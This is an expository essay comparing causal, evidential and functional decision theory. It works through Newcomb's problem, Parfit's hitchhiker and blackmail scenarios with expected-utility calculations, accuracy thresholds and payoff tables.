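# Paying or refusing when survival is at stake: causal, evidential and functional decision theory compared

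## The three theories and how to set up a case

Decision theory studies how a person ought to choose when she is unsure what each of her options will bring. Most of the philosophers, economists and statisticians who work on it broadly agree that she should weight the value of each possible result of an act by its probability, add these up, and choose the act with the highest total. They disagree about which probabilities to use. The disagreement matters most when she faces a predictor, meaning anyone or anything that acts on a forecast of her choice.

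*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a rescue, in which people who would pay do better, and a threat, in which people who would refuse do better. In the rescue, a driver finds a woman dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 on arrival, when he can no longer make her pay. Once she is in the city, she gains nothing by paying, yet people who would keep the money mostly die in the desert. In the threat, a blackmailer starts a computer program that will publish ruinous information about himself and his victim unless she sends $1,000 within a day. He starts it only if he is quite sure that she will pay. Once the program is running, paying $1,000 saves her from losing $1,000,000, yet people who would refuse hardly ever receive the demand.

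Three theories give different accounts of what to do in such cases. Evidential decision theory (EDT) goes back to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and causal decision theory (CDT) to work by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, David Lewis and others from the late 1970s on. Functional decision theory (FDT) is much newer. Yudkowsky and Soares set it out at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Levinstein and Soares presented it to philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020).

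### Expected utility, conditioning and intervening

The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability if she performs the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome, if a) × U(outcome)

Suppose a coin toss has determined whether a box holds £1,000,000 or nothing, and each pound is worth one unit of utility. Taking the box then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000. All three theories use this formula, but they interpret the "if" in "the probability of an outcome if the agent takes this action" differently.

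One reading of "if" is conditional probability. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is P(A and B) divided by P(A). This is the share of cases where A holds in which B holds too. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, lecture notes by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, illustrates its use with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 5 to her if she hasn't studied and 1 if she has, while failing is worth −2 if she hasn't studied and −8 if she has. She notices that she does better without studying whether she passes or fails. Decision theorists say that not studying *dominates* studying, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better when the state of the world is held fixed.

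Her reasoning is bad, because studying changes her chance of passing. If she is 90% confident of passing given that she studies and 20% confident given that she does not, studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. So a dominance argument works only when the states are independent of the acts. According to Schwarz's notes, EDT and CDT disagree about what kind of independence this requires. EDT requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, so that the act is no evidence about them, while CDT requires only that the act has no influence on them.

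CDT's defenders often explain what influence is with a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. For example, air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so the graph has an arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm, but none between needle and storm. Suppose the needle is low on 20% of days, and that storms follow on 80% of those days and on 10% of the rest. If someone reads a low needle, she should expect a storm with probability 0.8. But if she pushes the needle down with her finger, she learns nothing about the pressure, so the probability for her stays at its overall level, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

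Pushing the needle is an intervention, for which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(·). P(storm | low) is 0.8, while P(storm | do(low)) is 0.24. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes modeling an agent's choice the same way, by finding the node for her act, cutting the arrows that lead into it, setting the node to the act under consideration, and tracing the effects along the arrows that lead out. Everything upstream of the node stays the same.

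The two readings also require different data. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that one can estimate conditional probabilities by observing what similar agents choose and how they fare. Estimating the effect of an intervention requires something like a randomised trial in which an outsider assigns the acts. If there is a predictor, it must also be unable to foresee those assignments.

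### The three rules

Write V for the utility of the outcome, E for an expected value, and x for what the agent has observed before she chooses. In the formulas of Yudkowsky and Soares, slightly shortened, the agent picks the act a that maximises one of these quantities:

- EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(x) = a))

Under EDT, she chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it, given what she already knows. In effect, she asks which act would be the best news. Under CDT, she chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause.

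A simple example shows the difference between these two. An agent may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. *Given* that she takes the $1, she probably had a good reason. There may have been a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000, for example. If she *were* to take it, as things stand, she would have $99 less than if she had taken the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with CDT on this point, and both CDT and FDT use the second kind of "if".

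In FDT, the agent intervenes on an unusual node, the output of her decision function. A decision function is a rule, treated as a mathematical function, that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. In the formula, FDT(x) stands for its output on the observation x (the full notation also lists her beliefs and her graph as inputs). Under FDT, she chooses the output that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on it, including accurate predictions of it.

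Yudkowsky and Soares call two things *subjunctively dependent* when both depend on the same function's output, so that both would differ if that output differed, even if neither causes the other. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if the sum were different, both displays would be different. A predictor who has worked through the agent's reasoning is related to her in roughly the same way. FDT gives no weight to other correlations, such as both calculators happening to be pink, since replacing one with a green calculator would not change the other's color.

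Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a problem with the formula. A function that returns one act on a given input could not have returned another, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have had a different sum. FDT therefore requires counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" clause could not be true. This means the graph must be supplied with the right arrows already drawn, and nobody has a general method for finding them. Critics also doubt that a past prediction depends on a later choice in any sense that should guide action.

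Observation also plays a different role in the third formula. Under EDT and CDT, the agent *updates* her probabilities on what she has observed before she compares acts. Under FDT, the observation x only determines which output she considers, namely the output for someone who has seen x. MacDermott and colleagues accordingly describe FDT as CDT with two changes: the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act, and the effects of that choice include its logical consequences.

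The three theories agree on most everyday decisions. If everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it, conditioning and both kinds of intervention give the same number.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1960, the physicist William Newcomb invented the standard case in which the theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left, after putting the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only box B.

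Under EDT the agent conditions on each act, so the probability that box B is full is 0.99 given that she takes only that box and 0.01 given that she takes both. Under FDT she gets the same two probabilities by considering what her decision function might return. If it returned "one box", an accurate predictor would have foreseen that and filled box B, and if it returned "both", the predictor would have left it empty. Under CDT she removes the link between her act and whatever made it predictable, so the probability p that box B is full is the same for either act.

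| Theory | Only box B | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT and FDT | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 |
| CDT | p × 1,000,000 | p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 |

Under CDT, taking both boxes is worth exactly 1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is. The 2017 paper mistakenly prints 999,000 for one-boxing in its EDT calculation. The probabilities in the paper give 990,000, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares print for FDT.

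An agent who follows CDT can work out in advance that she will take both boxes, and so can the predictor. She should therefore set p near 0.01, which makes two-boxing worth 11,000 to her, the same figure as under EDT and FDT. The theories disagree about what one-boxing would have brought her. Under CDT, it would have brought her 10,000, because box B would most likely still have been empty. Under EDT and FDT, it would have brought her 990,000.

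Under EDT and FDT, one-boxing is better even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If the predictor has an error rate of e in both directions, one-boxing is worth (1 − e) × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth e × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so one-boxing is worth more as long as e is below 0.4995.

If an agent using EDT is already certain that she will take both boxes, she gives one-boxing probability zero, so probabilities conditional on one-boxing are undefined. EDT's formula then leaves out one-boxing, and she takes both boxes. The EDT figures above therefore assume that she gives each act a nonzero probability.

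The argument for two-boxing starts from dominance. If the contents of box B are held fixed, taking both boxes always yields 1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument just restates CDT's way of comparing options. One can also hold fixed the *match* between forecast and choice, and then switching from one box to two leaves the agent with less money. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that dominance is not a neutral way to decide between the theories, because the answer depends on what one may hold fixed, as the earlier example of the student's exam showed.

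Two-boxers also have an argument that does not rely on a table of states. In his notes, Schwarz imagines a friend who helped fill the boxes and has the agent's interests at heart. This friend would advise taking both boxes whether box B is empty or full. The agent knows that someone with all the facts would give her this advice, so she hardly needs to hear it. A one-boxer can answer that box B is usually empty for people disposed to follow this advice. The two-boxer will agree, but add that by the time the agent chooses, she cannot change what is in the box.

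*Precommitment* means binding oneself in advance to a later act. An agent who follows CDT will eagerly sign a contract to take only box B if she is offered it before the predictor makes a forecast, because signing causes the predictor to fill the box. She will decline the same contract if it is offered afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares count her eagerness to sign against CDT. They argue that if binding oneself to an act is rational, so is predictably behaving as though one had. By their account, some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess, accept the mismatch and hold that being inconsistent over time can be rational.

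### A price for staying alive

Cases about survival need a common scale for life and money. Yudkowsky and Soares measure utility in dollars and count being left to die as a loss of 1,000,000. More generally, let L be the value to the agent of staying alive and c the price of the costly act, in the same units, with L larger than c. Death scores 0, survival scores L, and paying subtracts c either way, so an agent who pays and lives ends with L − c, and one who pays and dies ends with −c. Only the ratio c/L affects which act ranks higher, because multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. With the usual figures of L = 1,000,000 and c = 1,000, the ratio is 0.001.

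Giving L a finite value is a substantive assumption because it commits the agent to an exchange rate between money and the risk of death. If c/L is 0.001, she is indifferent between paying c and accepting an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Many people would reject any such rate. Making L infinite does not capture their view, because a 1% chance of survival and a 99% chance would then have the same infinite expected utility. One could instead rank acts by the chance of survival and use money only to break ties, but a person who did so would give up everything she owned for the smallest gain in safety.

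The two letters also leave out whatever the agent owes to other people. A rescued hitchhiker may feel bound by gratitude or by her word, and someone under threat may worry about who the blackmailer will target next. If the agent cares about such things, they belong in her utilities. For example, if the hitchhiker wants to repay the driver, c is smaller or zero. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that moral feeling partly explains why so many people would pay the driver yet take both boxes in a case with the same structure.

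### Facts to settle before calculating

Setting up a case starts with establishing what the predictor responds to. Suppose Newcomb's predictor uses only age, sex and education, which predict people's choices well. Under FDT, the agent takes both boxes, because a different output from her decision function would not change these traits. Under EDT, her choice depends on what she knows. If she knows which traits count and what the predictor infers from them, her choice gives her no further evidence about box B, so she takes both. Otherwise her choice is still evidence, and she takes one box if that evidence is strong enough.

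In Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), the same question decides which theory a policy-maker should choose for a whole population. Let Δ be how much the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. A population of CDT agents, who take both boxes, does better than a population of one-boxing EDT agents if Δ is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001. If the predictor works from fixed traits, Δ is zero and the two-boxers come out 1,000 ahead. If the predictor can also read signs produced by the way of deciding, such as eye movements or neural activity, Δ may approach 1 and the one-boxers do much better. The story of the boxes is compatible with either predictor, so people who argue about Newcomb's problem may be picturing different ones.

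An accuracy of 99% also combines two error rates. Let e₁ be the probability that the predictor wrongly expects a one-boxer to take both boxes, and e₂ the probability that she wrongly expects a two-boxer to take one. One-boxing is better under EDT when 1 − e₁ − e₂ exceeds 0.001, and under FDT too if the forecasts depend on the decision function. Suppose 99% of people take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. She is right 99% of the time, but e₁ is 1 and e₂ is 0, so one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get 1,000. In a rescue, the corresponding errors are leaving a payer to die and saving someone who will not pay, and a driver may well be more prone to one than the other.

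What the agent has seen when she chooses can reverse a theory's verdict. Suppose box B is transparent, and the predictor fills it if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. If the agent sees the million, under EDT she now takes both boxes, as she does under CDT, because her act is no longer evidence about contents she can already see.

Under FDT she still takes one box, and the reason is clearest in terms of a *policy*, a plan that assigns an act to each observation she might make. A policy's prior expected value is its expected utility calculated before she learns which situation she is in. For a policy of taking only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, this is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010. For a policy of always taking both, it is 11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that compares whole policies,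 though for the cases in their paper it gives the same results as choosing one output at a time. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the verdict to the absence of updating and note that a version of CDT that did not update would one-box here too. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues for taking both boxes because this guarantees the agent $1,000 more than she would otherwise get, even though nearly everyone who takes one box, irrationally in his view, ends up with a million.

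If the boxes are open, the case must also specify exactly what the predictor forecasts. An agent who always does the opposite of what the boxes indicate would falsify any forecast of what she will actually do. A forecast of what she would do if she saw full boxes avoids this problem, because it can be correct whether or not she ever sees them.

Finally, the description has to cover the agent about whom the predictor is wrong. Soares and Fallenstein give an early version of the threat in which a researcher who predicts perfectly releases a computer virus only when quite sure that his target will pay $100 million to stop it. Someone who would refuse never faces the virus, so she loses nothing by being willing to refuse. If the researcher is instead wrong about one refuser in every 1,000, that refuser loses at least $150 million. The average loss is about $150,000 per refuser, far less than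 the $100 million demanded, but the unlucky refuser already faces the virus when she decides. If she would die rather than lose money, an error rate of only c/L makes the average loss from refusing as large as the loss from paying.

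## Paying a rescuer once you are safe

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), tells the original rescue story in the first person, and nobody dies in it. His car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises her a great reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. When he lies, a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also knows that he is "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, handing over the reward would be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, so she leaves him to spend the night in the desert.

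Parfit considers the objection that the stranded man could simply decide at the roadside to keep his promise, since deciding this would be good for him. Parfit replies that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do, and a man who knows he is never self-denying knows he will not pay once he is home. The man would have been better off if he had been trustworthy, but Parfit holds that a disposition worth having can lead to irrational acts.

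Later writers raised the stakes. The Alignment Forum wiki page *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes an earlier post in which the traveller is running out of water and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading faces. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the fee is $1,000, the traveller's life is worth $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. We can use these figures to work out what each theory advises.

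### The choice in the city

The agent chooses after she has arrived. On the scale introduced earlier, she ends with 999,000 if she pays and 1,000,000 if she keeps the money.

Under CDT, she treats her rescue as fixed, because nothing she does at the cash machine can put her back in the desert. Keeping the money is worth 1,000 more, so she refuses.

Under EDT she gets the same two figures and also refuses. EDT tells her to condition on everything she knows, and she already knows that she was rescued. The fact that payers nearly always survive and refusers nearly always die therefore gives her no reason to pay. This often surprises people who know that EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

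Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers are stranded, and the driver is wrong about 1% of each group. He takes 990 payers and 10 refusers to the city. Someone who learns only that a certain traveller is a payer should be 99% confident that she survived. Of the 1,000 people who reached the city, 990 pay and 10 keep their money. All of them are alive, so within this group keeping the money is not correlated with dying. A traveller in the city has good evidence that she will pay, but paying gives her no further evidence that she was rescued. In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without having seen inside box B, so her choice can still give her evidence about its contents.

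If she imagines keeping the money, she should therefore conclude that the driver made one of his rare mistakes. But if he were certain to be right, no traveller could reach the city and keep her money, and EDT's formula would leave out refusing, as it does any act with probability zero. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, gives its predictor a small chance of error to avoid this distraction.

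Under FDT she pays. Her observation that she is in the city only selects which output of her decision function to consider, here the one for someone who has arrived, and she compares two hypotheses about it:

- If the output is "pay", the driver most likely foresaw this and took her: 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010.
- If the output is "refuse", he most likely foresaw that and left her: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000.

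The 0.99 multiplies 999,000 because she pays only if she is rescued. These figures are also the prior expected values of the two policies, since a policy only has to specify what she does in the city. If she is left in the desert, she has no choice about paying.

This argument works even if the driver doesn't reason as she does. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that a predictor can use a different decision function from the agent's, so long as it takes hers as an input. According to Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, what she would do in the city determines what she expects to do there, and she cannot keep that expectation from showing on her face.

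People who follow CDT or EDT can accept all of this arithmetic. They agree that payers have much better prospects before the driver arrives, but deny that this gives someone who is already safe a reason to pay. Lewis argued similarly about Newcomb's problem in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, saying that the riches were reserved for the irrational.

### How accurate the driver must be

Let p be the driver's accuracy, the same for payers and refusers, with L for the value of staying alive and c for the fee. A payer survives with probability p and then has L − c. A refuser survives with probability 1 − p and then has L. Paying is the better policy when

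p(L − c) > (1 − p)L

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in L gives

(2p − 1)L > pc

which is the same as p > 1/(2 − c/L). With c = 1,000 and L = 1,000,000, the driver's accuracy must exceed about 50.03%. If the agent values her life at ten million, it only has to exceed 50.0025%. The threshold falls towards 50% as L grows, since even a slight difference in the chance of rescue is then worth more than the fee. A high fee has the opposite effect:

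| Fee as a share of the value of life | Accuracy above which paying is the better policy |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.03% |
| 10% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 90.9% |

If the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time, paying is the better policy for any fee up to about $989,900. Under FDT, she would therefore pay nearly as much as her life is worth to her, even after she is already safe.

As in Newcomb's problem, the two error rates may differ. Let the driver rescue payers with probability r₁ and refusers with probability r₀. Paying is the better policy when r₁(L − c) > r₀L, which means r₀/r₁ must be below 1 − c/L, here 0.999. A suspicious driver who takes 10% of payers and 1% of refusers is wrong about most payers, but payers still expect 99,900 and refusers only 10,000. If a trusting driver takes every payer and 99.95% of refusers, payers expect 999,000, which is less than the 999,500 refusers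 expect.

The 99% in the story also differs from the p in the formula. Yudkowsky and Soares's driver detects *lies*, and a traveller who sincerely expects to pay isn't lying, even if she changes her mind at the cash machine. They assume that followers of CDT and EDT are clever enough to foresee their own choices. Suppose instead that she foresees her choice correctly 90% of the time, whichever choice it is. The driver's forecast is right if he and she are both right or both wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. That is still far above the threshold. But if her prediction of her own choice is no better than a coin toss, he learns nothing useful from her face, p drops to 0.5, and refusing becomes the better policy.

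### The same case with two transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that paying the driver is "precisely equivalent" to one-boxing in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, which they credit to Gary Drescher. Readers can check this by matching the parts of the two stories.

The driver forecasts what the traveller would do once she was in the city, and the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if she faced full boxes. In both stories, a favourable forecast brings the large benefit before the agent chooses. She sees that she has the benefit, and can then keep $1,000 or give it up. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* therefore represents the rescue with a graph like the one for Newcomb's problem. In the rescue graph, the driver's forecast may also influence the act, because the agent learns the forecast before she acts.

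The payoffs match too, apart from a constant:

| What happens | Rescue | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable forecast, she gives up $1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Favourable forecast, she keeps it | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Unfavourable forecast | 0 | 1,000 |

Every number in the right-hand column is 1,000 higher because the boxes case counts from zero, while the rescue case counts from a traveller who already has $1,000 in the bank. Adding the same amount to every outcome changes no ranking under any of the three theories. The advantage of the better policy is also the same, at 989,010 − 10,000 = 979,010 in the rescue and 990,010 − 11,000 = 979,010 with the boxes. Both cases have the threshold (2p − 1)L > pc.

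Newcomb's original problem, in which box B is opaque, has a slightly higher threshold of 50.05%, because someone who takes only box B gives up $1,000 even when it is empty. A traveller who would have paid loses no money if the driver leaves her.

Unlike a traveller left in the desert, an agent who sees an empty box B still has a choice to make. The table assumes that she then takes the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares leave this open and write q for the probability that she does. One-boxing on seeing the full box is then worth 990,000 + 10q, and two-boxing is worth 10,010 + 990q (the paper misprints the 10,010). One-boxing is worth at least 979,010 more whatever q is, so the extra choice doesn't change FDT's verdict.

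The match also depends on both predictors being able to foresee the same things. Arbital describes an agent facing transparent boxes who resolves to wait until evening and take one box only if the stock market has risen by then. If the predictor can foresee this, she can infer from a full box that the market will probably rise, and bet on it. A driver who reads faces can't foresee tomorrow's share prices, so a traveller could learn nothing about them from being rescued. For an agent who simply chooses between keeping $1,000 and giving it up, the cases are equivalent.

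### Why people might judge the two cases differently

A person who would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes therefore needs to explain why they treat the two cases differently. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some philosophers have this pair of intuitions. They guess that the moral feeling mentioned earlier may contribute, and that the difference may also arise because death in the desert stands out in one story and the visible money stands out in the other. They report no data on how many people judge the cases differently.

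The available evidence is thin and comes from other problems. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that 31.19% of philosophers surveyed in 2020 accepted or leaned towards taking one box, but that question concerned the standard Newcomb's problem. Schwarz writes that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class reasoned as EDT recommends. Many of them agreed "after some back and forth" that their argument, which was about committing oneself to one box, also supported one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. Perhaps people who think in terms of commitment are less torn between the cases than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. But this was one class in discussion with its teacher, and Schwarz does not mention asking the students about the hitchhiker.

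Gratitude is the easiest explanation to assess, because it is part of the traveller's utilities. If repaying the driver is worth more than $1,000 to her, she should pay according to all three theories, so her willingness to pay is no evidence for FDT. The same applies if she feels she must keep her promises. Arbital grants in a note that its readers would pay out of honesty, then asks whether they would survive if they were perfectly selfish. That is the right question, although it's doubtful that readers can set aside their honesty when they consult their intuitions.

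A better test would change the stories one feature at a time. To remove gratitude and promising, an unmanned vehicle could scan stranded travellers without asking them anything, and the fee could be a banknote that the traveller burns on arrival. Someone who still thinks she should burn it isn't moved by what she owes to a rescuer. To test vividness, the only dose of a medicine the agent needs could be put in box B, where she can see it, with the $1,000 left in box A. If people now leave the money behind, imagining death probably drove their answers about the desert. The test should also vary the fee. Many people who would give up $1,000 out of $1,000,000 might balk at paying $900,000 once they were safe, though FDT still recommends paying it to a driver who is right 99% of the time.

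Even if framing explains the difference, it doesn't show which intuition to reject. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that neither deserves much trust and argue for one-boxing on other grounds, including that an agent should act as she would have precommitted to act. A defender of CDT can say that the intuition about the boxes is more reliable, since nobody there has done the agent a favour, and that feelings about promises distort the judgement about the driver. She can then be consistent by taking both boxes and refusing to pay the driver. The stated payoffs alone can't justify treating equivalent cases differently, but the equivalence supports FDT only for someone who is more confident about paying the driver than about taking the second box.

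### Other drivers, and a binding promise

If the driver rescues everyone he meets, regardless of any forecast, a payer ends with 999,000 and a refuser with 1,000,000. If the traveller cares only about her life and her money, all three theories recommend keeping the $1,000. FDT recommends paying for a benefit only when the benefit depended on what one's decision function would return.

Now suppose the driver wants to rescue only payers but can't read faces, so he tosses a coin. Payers expect 0.5 × 999,000 = 499,500 and refusers expect 500,000, and all three theories again advise refusing. They also advise refusing if he judges by the traveller's clothes, even if well-dressed travellers do pay more often. Her clothes, like the age or education of someone facing Newcomb's problem, do not depend on her decision function. But a driver who can't read faces might have known her for years, or have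 read an essay in which she worked out what she would do in this situation. If something like this makes his forecast track her reasoning accurately enough, FDT again recommends paying.

Finally, suppose she can bind herself at the roadside, for example by signing an irrevocable authorisation that transfers the $1,000 on arrival. If the driver can verify it, he is certain to take her, and she ends with 999,000. Under CDT she signs because signing causes the rescue, and under EDT she signs because it is strong evidence that she will be rescued. Under either theory, she would refuse to pay in the city without the document and so expects only 10,000, which makes signing worth 989,000 to her. Under FDT she already expects 989,010 without signing. The document protects her only against the 1% chance that the driver misreads her, so it is worth 9,990 to her.

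Under CDT and EDT, she would decline the same document once she was in the city, so timing matters here as it does with the contract in Newcomb's problem. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that an agent following EDT can benefit from precommitting only if, before she learns the crucial fact, she fully understands the situation and has a chance to bind herself. A stranded traveller may well meet these conditions, because the driver names his terms before he decides whether to take her. Someone who first hears of the predictor while looking at two full boxes has had no chance to bind herself, and under EDT she takes both.

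## Giving in to a threat or refusing it

Unlike the stranded traveller, who is better off if the driver expects her to pay, the target of a threat is better off if the blackmailer expects her to refuse. In the threat described earlier, which Yudkowsky and Soares call *mechanical blackmail*, a program publishes ruinous information unless the victim sends $1,000. Publication would do $1,000,000 of damage to the victim and the same to the blackmailer, who can't stop the program once he has started it. He predicts perfectly what she would do on receiving his demand and starts the program if and only if he predicts that she would pay.

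Suppose the demand has arrived. Under CDT, she treats the running program as fixed, so she pays because she would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. Under EDT, she has already updated on the demand, so she compares the same two losses and also pays.

Under FDT, she considers what her decision function might return in response to the demand. If it returned "pay", the blackmailer would have foreseen this and started the program, and she would lose $1,000. If it returned "refuse", he would have left the program alone, and she would lose nothing. She therefore refuses, even though this means comparing paying with a situation in which she never received the demand she is now reading. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence because they think an agent should allow that if her act were different, she might have observed something different.

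A perfect predictor never threatens a refuser, so we have to let the blackmailer make mistakes to see what a refuser can lose. We can also put the victim's life at stake, in a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss. The program will switch off her pacemaker unless she pays $1,000 within a day. If it does, the police will trace the crime to the blackmailer, who will spend decades in prison. The victim ends with L if she never gets the demand, L − c if she gets it and pays, and 0 if she gets it and refuses. With L = 1,000,000 and c = 1,000, her losses match those in the original case, so one calculation covers both.

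### How rarely the blackmailer must err

Let a be the probability that the blackmailer sends the demand to someone who would pay, and b the probability that he sends it to someone who would refuse. Assume for now that he never harms anyone who pays, and that the program always harms anyone who refuses. A payer then expects L − ac and a refuser expects L − bL. Refusing is the better policy when

bL < ac

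which is the same as b/a < c/L. With the usual figures, the blackmailer must threaten refusers less than one thousandth as often as he threatens payers.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples in which payers always receive the demand, so a is 1. In the first, the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. In the second, they write that FDT recommends paying at an error rate of 0.011%. This must be a misprint for 0.11%, because refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011%, but $1,100 at 0.11%.

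If the victim values her life at ten million, the limit on b/a falls from 0.1% to 0.01%:

| Value at stake | Chance that a refuser gets the demand | Average loss from refusing | Loss from paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 900 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11% | 1,100 | 1,000 | Pay |
| 10,000,000 | 0.09% | 9,000 | 1,000 | Pay |
| 10,000,000 | 0.009% | 900 | 1,000 | Refuse |

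Higher stakes therefore make it harder to justify refusing a threat, just as they made it easier to justify paying the driver in the desert. As L grows, FDT increasingly favours the policy with the better chance of survival, which in both cases is paying. Payers in the desert survive more often than refusers. Payers under threat always survive, while refusers die whenever the blackmailer misjudges them.

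Refusing the blackmailer also requires a much more accurate predictor than paying the driver does. If the blackmailer has the same error rate e for payers and refusers, then a is 1 − e and b is e, and refusing is better only if e is below c/(L + c), or just under 0.1%. He must therefore be right more than 99.9% of the time, while the driver had to be right only about 50.03%. The predictors in most of Yudkowsky and Soares's other examples are right 99% of the time. Against a blackmailer with that accuracy, paying costs $990 on average and refusing costs $10,000, so FDT recommends giving in.

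Whether refusing is the better policy also depends on how large the demand is relative to the threatened loss. If the computer virus in Soares and Fallenstein would cost its target exactly $150 million, against a demand of $100 million, c/L is two thirds, and refusing is better against any blackmailer who is right more than 60% of the time. FDT limits what a blackmailer can demand but doesn't protect the agent completely. In the 2017 version, where c/L is 0.001, a blackmailer with 99% accuracy could raise his demand to about $10,100 and an agent who follows FDT would still pay, while an agent who follows CDT would pay up to nearly $1,000,000.

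Before any demand arrives, CDT and EDT agents can use the same rule to decide whether to bind themselves to refuse. Suppose the blackmailer always threatens payers and can read a contract as well as he reads people. If he never errs, a contract that commits an agent to refusing is worth $1,000 to her. At an error rate of 0.09% it is worth $100, and at 0.11% she should decline it. Once the demand has arrived, she would decline it whatever the error rate. An FDT agent refuses or pays, whichever the best contract would have required. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she wouldn't want to switch to CDT for this one decision, even after receiving the demand, because she reasons that a decision function that allowed such a switch would attract blackmail.

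### Robbers who threaten everyone

FDT sometimes recommends giving in to a threat, though people sometimes take it to mean that one should never do so. Suppose a robber with a gun stops everyone who walks down a certain path and shoots those who keep their money. He doesn't predict who will pay, so a and b are equal and b/a is 1. Since L is larger than c, b/a is greater than c/L, and all three theories recommend handing over the money. Refusing would help the victim only if being a refuser made the threat less likely.

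The robber may still depend on how people behave in general, because he would not profit from robbery if nobody ever paid. FDT can take this into account when many people reason alike. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about voting. In their example, ten people must each decide whether to spend $1,000 to vote, and each gains $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If they all follow CDT, each votes only if she is already convinced that the other nine will. If they all follow FDT and know this, each treats the others' choices as depending on the same reasoning as hers, and they all vote.

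To apply this to robbery, let s be the share of people on the path who reason as the victim does. Assume that everyone else pays and that the number of robberies is proportional to the share of people who pay. If their shared reasoning led the victim and those like her to refuse, robberies would fall to 1 − s times their former level, so b/a is 1 − s. Refusing is then better only if s exceeds 99.9%, so FDT recommends paying here too unless almost everyone on the path reasons as she does.

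### Facing ruin to save a dollar

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to FDT's verdict on a much smaller demand. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public, and she can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1 once. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay, and he calls FDT's recommendation to refuse "insane". He considers it irrelevant that refusers are less likely to be blackmailed, because she is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

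He adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so someone who follows FDT could end up in this position. The victim is also certain that she will never face a similar threat again. Otherwise, CDT could recommend refusing too, because her choice might affect what other blackmailers do. If paying $1,000 today would bring a thousand more demands of the same size, she would lose less by letting the first blackmailer carry out his threat.

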